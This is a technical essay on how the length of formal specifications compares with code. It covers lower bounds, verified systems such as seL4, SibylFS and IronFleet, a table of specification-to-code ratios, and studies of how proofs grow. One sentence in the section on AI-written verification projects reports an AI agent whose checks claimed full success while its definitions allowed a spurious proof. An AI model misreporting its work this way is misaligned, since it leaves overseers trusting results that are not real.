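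Nobody could use the search program, because an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 characters, and most proofs are longer. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, constructs an improved program that searches for proofs about other programs instead of about single outputs. It is at most a constant longer than the shortest program that provably computes the specified function. On large inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as any other program with a provable time limit that is quick to calculate. But it may first have to search for a proof, and Hutter's formula allows for more than 10³⁰⁰ steps to find one of only 1,000 bits.

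Hutter adds that the theory can't prove his program correct. Such a proof would also show that the theory is free of contradictions, and Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this kind can show that about itself. The simple search has the same limitation. The bound therefore compares the specification with all programs that satisfy it, including some that the theory can't verify.

The search program ignores speed, so the bound allows a specification to omit everything programmers add to make code fast, including most of Timsort, the carries in X25519 and the way ext4 arranges data on disk. The specification can't omit arbitrary rules, because even the search program needs them.

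A lookup table is the clearest case. Suppose a program must return a number from 0 to 255 for each of n product codes, and the numbers follow no pattern:

```
specification:   f(0) = 17 and f(1) = 203 and f(2) = 88 and ...
program:         return [17, 203, 88, ...][code]
```

Every number in the table appears once in the specification and once in the program. For almost all tables, no specification can be much shorter than the table. Each number takes 8 bits, so there are 2⁸ⁿ possible tables of n numbers. Fewer than 2⁸ⁿ⁻²⁰ texts are shorter than 8n − 20 bits, and each can specify at most one complete table. So fewer than one table in a million has a specification more than 20 bits shorter than the table. For 1,000 product codes, the table has 8,000 bits, and a saving of 20 bits is about two and a half characters. If the numbers followed a pattern, such as `f(i) = i mod 256`, the specification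 and the program would both shrink to a line.

The bound works in only one direction, so a specification can be much longer than the shortest program that satisfies it, as directory listings show. The bound also limits only length, and a formula may be easier or harder to read than code of the same length.

### Ways to shorten a specification

A specification can get around the bound by requiring less. If it lets a program return anything for half of the product codes, it needs only the other half of the table. The newer version of SPEC.md, OpenAI's *Symphony Service Specification*, marks some behaviour as "implementation-defined", so each implementation of Symphony can choose what to do. Each must document its choice, though, and users who care about it have to read that documentation too. Leaving behaviour open can even lengthen a specification if the author has to describe exactly which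 results are allowed. SibylFS, for example, needs its two sets of names only because POSIX leaves the results of directory listings partly open.

Reusing trusted definitions helps when many people need the same ones, as with CompCert's definition of C. Before Sail, research groups often wrote their own definitions of small parts of an instruction set, and each group had to check its own work. The RISC-V Foundation has since adopted the Sail definition, and tools translate it for several proof assistants. In the lower bound, a shared definition moves text from S into the constant c. Sharing doesn't help with rules specific to one product, such as Symphony's retry delays.

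Simplifying the product shortens both the specification and the code. *Flashix*, a verified file system, has a specification with 16 operations and three state variables. None of the operations handles symbolic links. Listing a directory returns all the names at once, so nobody can change the directory halfway through, and the specification doesn't need SibylFS's two sets. But programs that use symbolic links won't run on Flashix unchanged. Arm has the same problem on a larger scale, because removing the odd rule about register 31 would break existing software.

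The last possibility is to prove less, as with memory safety and isolation. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, calls this partial verification. POSIX has a good candidate:

```
if an operation returns an error, the file system is the same as before
```

Ridge and colleagues proved that, in an earlier version of SibylFS, a call that returns an error leaves the file system unchanged. To understand this property, readers need to know what counts as part of the file system, but they don't need the rules about which error to return. Their tests found that FreeBSD violated the property. When asked, with certain options, to create a file in place of a symbolic link to a directory, FreeBSD returned an error but still deleted the link and put a new file there.

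One might prove that Symphony never runs more agents than its limit allows. This matters because agents cost money, but Gonzalez's Haskell version may well have had this property while its only agent did nothing useful.

### The sceptics

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks distinguished the essential complexity of software, which belongs to the problem, from the accidental complexity that tools and notation add. He thought much of the essential complexity is arbitrary, because software must fit institutions and systems that other people designed. Writing a complete and consistent specification was therefore the hardest part of the job, and even a perfect proof could show only that a program meets its specification.

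The lower bound supports Brooks where software must follow arbitrary rules exactly. He also doubted that accidental complexity still accounted for nine tenths of programmers' effort. But for some verified software, such as HACL*'s X25519 and Amazon's ShardStore, the specification or models are less than a tenth as long as the code. These cases don't refute Brooks, because he was writing about effort and about software in general. They do show that the length of a specification relative to its code varies greatly between kinds of software.

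Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read the proof, discuss it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for a long and boring proof about a program. They also pointed out that real programs consist largely of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered too ad hoc to verify.

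Proof checkers have resolved the first objection for proofs, but it still applies to specifications. CompCert's definition of C and the Sail definition of RISC-V have many users who test them and report mistakes, while a specification of one company's billing system might have two readers. SibylFS specifies error codes precisely for four platforms, which partly resolves the second objection, but it takes thousands of lines.

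*The Specification Spectrum* goes further than Brooks, claiming that for messy real-world applications a complete formal specification is often "significantly harder and longer" to write than the application itself, but it gives no line counts. The claim is plausible for software with many rules and little optimisation, and SibylFS is longer than Liu and colleagues' small file system. For ext4 the claim would be far from true, unless extending SibylFS to cover crashes and disk errors made it several times as long.

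*A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, a forum discussion that Gabriella439 opened about Gonzalez's post, contains the usual reply to such claims. One participant wrote that it is often easier to state properties of a system than to implement them, and another that it is easier to check whether a number is prime than to generate a prime. The rejoinder was that checking one output is much easier than checking that an algorithm always gives the right output. This is true, but a machine-checked proof covers every output, so the reader only has to judge the definition of a prime number. The usual reply is weaker for details such as a retry delay or an error code, which have no property simpler than the rule itself.

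The lower bound assumes that people know which outputs are acceptable, but Galois argues that for most systems nobody does. It says that useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean, easy to reason about and stable as the system evolves. They also tend to describe systems with clear boundaries, whose designers and users agree on what the system should do. A web browser doesn't fit this description, and Galois doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent specification of one.

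Galois's evidence comes from its own clients. Some offer two slides as a specification, and others offer 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois finds that a system breaks a requirement, clients may reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that behaviour six months ago. When Galois asks whether some behaviour should be allowed, clients often haven't thought about it. This evidence is anecdotal, but Galois earns its money from formal methods and has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

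File systems are a partial counterexample. They also had no agreed boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour, but Ridge and colleagues wrote a specification that matches real systems closely by describing the disagreements. This was possible because a few large projects determine how most file systems behave. Galois's specification of PDF was less successful.

Pavel Panchekha, who writes formal specifications of web page layout, says that most programs have many specifications at different levels, and that a single end-to-end specification is an unusual special case. On this view, people could prove that a browser keeps websites apart, and separately that a page's text never overlaps its buttons, without defining what a browser is. Each of these specifications could be fairly short, but together they would not cover most of what the browser does, so proving that the code meets them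 would not be a reason to skip reading it.

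## Specification and code sizes compared across projects

Brooks and Galois make claims about software in general, but we can calculate a specification-to-code ratio only for software that has a specification. Gernot Heiser's post about sorting, on his blog microkerneldude, also gives sizes for six verified systems. He collected them to show that researchers shouldn't compare projects by dividing lines of proof by lines of code. When a paper didn't give a specification's size, he got it from the developers.

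His six systems are seL4, CertiKOS (a kernel that can run on several processors at once), SeKVM (which protects the memory of virtual machines), Ironclad (a set of security-sensitive services) and two systems written in Rust. He leaves the last two unnamed because he criticises the paper that reported them. The people who verified them used Verus, which lets programmers write specifications and proofs alongside Rust code.

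The table below marks Heiser's systems with † and adds the cases from earlier sections, IronFleet, and two projects from 2025. One is Atmosphere, a microkernel verified with Verus. The other, described in *Converos*, modeled 12 concurrent parts of operating system kernels and checked the models by exploring their possible states, not by proof.

| Project | Lines of specification | Lines of code | Ratio |
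|---|---|---|---|
| ShardStore | 450 (Rust) | 44,048 (Rust) | 1% |
| Timsort | 14 (Rocq) | 505 (Java) | 3% |
| Cedar | 1,673 (Lean) | 15,693 (Rust) | 11% |
| Hyperkernel, state machine | 804 (Python) | 7,419 (C, assembly) | 11% |
| HACL* | 801 (F*) | 5,898 or 7,225 (C) | 14% or 11% |
| SibylFS, compared with ext4 | 5,981 (Lem) | 50,000 (C) | 12% |
| Symphony | English | Elixir | 17% |
| CertiKOS † | 1,400 (Rocq) | 6,500 (C, assembly) | 22% |
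| IronFleet | 1,400 (Dafny) | 5,114 (Dafny) | 27% |
| Atmosphere | At least 2,600 (Verus) | 6,048 (Rust) | At least 43% |
| SeKVM † | 1,700 (Rocq) | 3,800 (C, assembly) | 45% |
| Ironclad † | 3,500 (Dafny) | 7,000 (Dafny) | 50% |
| Larger unnamed system † | 2,300 (Verus) | 4,600 (Rust) | 50% |
| seL4 † | 4,900 (Isabelle) | 8,500 (C, assembly) | 58% |
| SHOLIS | About 300 pages (Z, English) | 27,000 (Ada) | Over 60% |
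| CompCert | 7,400 (Rocq) | 10,000 (Rocq) | 74% |
| French housing benefits | 7,000 (Catala) | The same 7,000 | 100% |
| Smaller unnamed system † | 600 (Verus) | 500 (Rust) | 120% |
| Insertion sort | 14 (Rocq) | 10 (Rocq) | 140% |
| Converos, 12 modules | PlusCal | Rust | 30% to 230% |
| lean-zip, round trip | 3, without definitions (Lean) | Lean | – |
| Memory safety | One sentence, without definitions | Any program | – |

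Four of Heiser's six systems have specifications between 45% and 58% as long as their code, so reading the specification instead of the code would cut the number of lines to read by about half. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than for ShardStore or Timsort. The 120% for the smaller unnamed system is imprecise because Heiser rounds to the nearest hundred lines, and the true figure could be from 100% to 144%.

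### Three ratios for one system

IronFleet shows how much the ratio of specification to code depends on what people count. Its two programs are IronKV, a key-value store that spreads its data over several computers, and IronRSL, which makes a group of servers behave like a single reliable one. IronKV's specification describes a hash table that clients can read and change. It takes 34 lines, and IronRSL's takes 85. The two specifications together are 2% as long as the code.

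The developers count another 1,281 lines as specification. Of these, 591 describe the interface to the network and the rest of the machine. Another 208 define temporal logic, which IronFleet needs to state that a server eventually answers, and most of the remainder states such requirements or supports them. The ratio of specification to code is 27% with everything included and 16% without the 591 interface lines.

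The 34-line specification is enough for someone who wants to know what IronKV does, but someone who relies on the theorem also has to check the description of the network. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in code that connects to the network and disk.

Atmosphere's developers list similar material. They assumed about 700 lines of facts about sequences and other data structures that Verus lacked. Another 1,900 lines specify small functions that Verus could not check. The table counts only these 2,600 lines, because the developers' figure of 20,098 lines of proof doesn't count the description of the system calls separately. They expect that the 700 lines could be proved later, and readers could then skip them. Atmosphere also has about 3,000 lines of trusted Rust that set up the hardware.

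### Why the ratios are hard to compare

Most of Heiser's kernels have specifications written in a proof assistant and code written in C, while Ironclad and IronFleet use Dafny for both. We saw with seL4 that the notation and the choice of which code to count can each change the ratio a lot.

Published counts can also be wrong or out of date. The paper that Heiser criticises gives 7.5 lines of proof per line of code for the larger unnamed system, but the updated figures he received give 2.3. People who worked on seL4 also disagree about how much of its proof was written by hand. The Trustworthy Systems page describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, whereas Heiser says that people wrote 165,000 and tools generated the rest.

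A more serious problem is that the specifications aren't equally complete. ShardStore's models leave out disk errors, and IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to recognise duplicate requests. A project can always improve its ratio of specification to code by requiring less of the code. One defect that remained in Philipp's software after proof was a post-quantum encoder that works for only one of the parameter sets it should support. A specification that covered the others would have been longer, or at least more general, and the encoder's proof would have failed.

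Specification and code sizes are hard to compare for AI-written projects because their published totals mostly combine specification with other text. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes programs that check the answers of automatic solvers. AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 87,245 lines of Rust in Verus and 44,653 lines of Isabelle for these programs. Neither total shows how many lines a person has to read. That reading matters because in one case an agent's checks reported full success even though its formal definitions allowed a spurious proof.

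*Vero* counts code and proof separately. In its tests, GPT-5.5 ended with a median of 65 lines of implementation and 1,077 lines of proof. These figures measure how much agents write to satisfy a specification, not the length of the specification itself.

### Specifications grow with the code

If specifications grew more slowly than code, the saving in length would increase as systems got larger. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues tested this within seL4 in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing* (2013). For each function that programs can call, they extracted the parts of the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code that the call can reach. They then put the text into a standard layout and counted the lines in each extract.

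*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports that longer slices of C code went with longer slices of abstract specification. It describes the relationship as linear, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect.

Staples and colleagues also estimated the size of each call from the user manual, using an international standard for measuring software by its requirements. These estimates correlated poorly with the lengths of both the specification and the code. A call that looks simple in the manual may therefore need a long formal specification.

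The result is limited to one kernel. The slices overlap because many calls use the same functions, such as those that look up a capability. A long shared function lengthens both the specification and the code of every call that uses it, which could make the correlation look stronger than it would be for separate pieces. A linear relationship also doesn't guarantee a constant ratio, because part of the specification might have a fixed length.

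The study gives no reason to expect larger systems to have proportionally shorter specifications. If seL4's ratio stayed the same in a kernel ten times as large, the larger kernel's specification would have about 49,000 lines, or 860 printed pages. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this "might appear worrisome" and recommend proving shorter properties of the specification, such as integrity and confidentiality.

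### Proofs grow faster

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined the proof lengths of 15,018 lemmas (statements with their own proofs) from six Isabelle projects with about 215,000 lines of proof. Four projects were parts of the seL4 verification. The other two were a formal definition of a Java-like language with threads and a verified program that solves logical formulas.

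They measured a statement by counting its supporting definitions, each of them once, however often the statement uses it. For the proof, they counted every line needed to prove the lemma, including the proofs of other lemmas it relies on within the same project. Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size in all six projects. Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, gives the best-fitting curve for each. For the proof that seL4 preserves its invariants, it is approximately:

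```
lines of proof  =  0.043 × n²  −  4.4 × n  +  100
```

Here n is the number of definitions that matter to the proof. By this formula, a statement with 400 definitions needs about 5,200 lines of proof, and one with 800 needs about 24,100, which is 4.6 times as many.

Suppose a kernel has 50 operations and must preserve 20 conditions. Proving that each operation preserves each condition takes 1,000 small proofs. If the kernel grows to 100 operations and 40 conditions, it takes 4,000.

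The curve fits some projects much better than others. For seL4's confidentiality proof, statement size explained only 15% of the variation in proof length, because many lemmas mentioned large definitions that their proofs never used. When Matichuk and colleagues left out those definitions, statement size explained 73%. But they could identify the unused definitions only after the proof was finished, so this measure can't predict how long a new project's proofs will be.

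In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 215 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. The curve fitted well in only 50 of them. These were mainly about software verification, so the pattern seems to hold for many programs. But the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29 among the best-fitting entries, so a curve from one project can't be used to estimate proof length in another.

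### How many definitions seL4's theorems depend on

Matichuk's counts also help answer a question that line counts leave open, namely how much lies behind a short theorem. They cover the main theorem of each seL4 proof:

- The theorem that the kernel preserves its invariants depends on 1,292 definitions.
- The integrity theorem depends on 1,395.
- The confidentiality theorem depends on 2,029.

These numbers are larger than a reader might expect, partly because one declaration in the source can create several definitions in Isabelle. They also include the whole abstract specification, though a reader interested only in isolation can skip its descriptions of individual calls.

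According to Matichuk, the integrity theorem builds on the specification and the invariants. If it uses everything that the invariant theorem uses, only about 100 definitions are specific to integrity. Someone who already trusts the kernel's specification would then have fewer definitions left to check.

The integrity theorem rests on 1,395 definitions, but its proof never uses the content of 312 of them. A mistake in one of these 312 does no harm, because the same proof would work with the correct definition in its place. A tool that listed such definitions would let reviewers skip more than a fifth of the total.

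### Splitting a system into modules

If the length of a proof grows with the square of the specification's length, splitting a system into modules should shorten the total proof. In Heiser's idealised example, a system is split into four equal modules. Each module's specification is a quarter as long as the original, so its proof is a sixteenth as long, and the four proofs together are a quarter as long as the original proof.

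He gives several reasons why the real saving would be smaller. The specifications of the modules will almost certainly be longer in total than the specification of the whole, and somebody has to prove that the modules work together. He also thinks splitting would hardly help with seL4, because nearly everything in the kernel is connected to everything else. Much of the proof effort went into conditions that involve the whole kernel.

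*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching, in 1.6 million lines of Rocq, most of them proof. Each kernel function has its own specification, but people don't have to trust most of these because they are only steps towards the top-level theorem. Modules can therefore make a proof easier without giving readers more to check, as long as somebody proves a theorem about the whole system. Without that theorem, readers have to check every module's specification and work out for themselves whether the modules fit together.

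### Which projects get into the table

The table isn't a random sample of software. People often choose to verify compilers and microkernels, which Galois argues are unusual in having a natural specification. The table also leaves out projects whose teams couldn't agree on a specification, because they have no ratio to report.

If doubling the specification makes the proof four times as long, projects with long specifications are also more likely to run out of money. Some teams avoid this by simplifying the system. The Hyperkernel's developers restricted what their kernel can do so that an automatic prover could handle it, and Flashix leaves out symbolic links. For these reasons, the ratios in the table are probably lower than they would be for complete specifications of ordinary business software.

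But selection can also push the ratios up. Verifying each line of code takes a lot of work, so teams have a reason to keep the implementation small, which raises the ratio of specification to code. The SibylFS specification, for example, is long compared with Liu and colleagues' compact file system but short compared with ext4. If somebody verified a large commercial kernel with the same interface as seL4, its ratio might be well below 58%.

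As AI makes proofs less work, effort should matter less when people choose which projects to verify. The xv6 kernel, which its developers wrote for students rather than for verification, is an early example. Tables comparing specification and code sizes might then include more software with long specifications, and the average ratio of specification to code could rise even if specifications got no worse.

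### What makes specifications short or long

Optimisation explains many of the lowest ratios, including those for Timsort, HACL* and ext4. Similarly, the 34 lines specifying IronKV's hash table leave out its code for moving data between computers and resending lost messages. We can test this explanation with simpler programs that do the same job. Replacing Timsort with insertion sort raises the ratio from 3% to 140%. Replacing HACL*'s C code with TweetNaCl raises it to 65% for the algorithms they share.

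Reusable definitions can make a high ratio of specification to code less of a burden. CompCert's ratio is high, at 74%, but all its users share the same definition of C. lean-zip's theorem takes three lines because Lean already defines bytes and arrays. Atmosphere's developers had to write definitions that a more mature Verus library might have supplied.

Interface detail, such as request formats and error codes, lengthens the specifications of kernels and file systems. Heiser describes a microkernel as what is left after someone has taken the easy parts out of a kernel, and it consists of little besides interface detail. That may be why the specification of the seL4 microkernel is more than half as long as its code, although its developers cared a great deal about speed.

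**Arbitrary rules** take up space in both the specification and the code. The French housing benefit rules are the extreme case, because the Catala specification is itself the program. Arm's instruction set and Symphony's retry delays are other examples. The lower bound in the previous section implies that no notation can remove such rules. Symphony's ratio of 17% is weak evidence against this, because its specification is in English, leaves some choices to the programmer and didn't reliably produce a working program.

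Partial specifications, such as those for memory safety and integrity or the Hyperkernel's declarative layer, are short because they leave most behaviour open. The KeY proof about Timsort also covers only a partial specification. Comparing the specification-to-code ratios of partial and complete specifications makes little sense.

Several projects belong to more than one group. ShardStore's 1%, for example, is due both to optimisation and to what its models leave out, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

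Cedar doesn't fit well into any group. Its model covers every decision the Rust code makes, and the Rust code's extra length doesn't make it faster. Cedar's low ratio therefore seems to result more from how people wrote the two programs than from what Cedar does.

CertiKOS's specification is 22% as long as its code, compared with 58% for seL4, although both are kernels. Heiser argues that simpler systems that look like seL4 always give up some generality or speed, but he doesn't say whether this applies to CertiKOS. Its proof is 95,000 lines long, about seven times what we would expect if proof length grew with the square of specification length and seL4 were typical. Simultaneous operations on several processors may account for some of the extra length, since they are hard to reason about even when the required result is simple.
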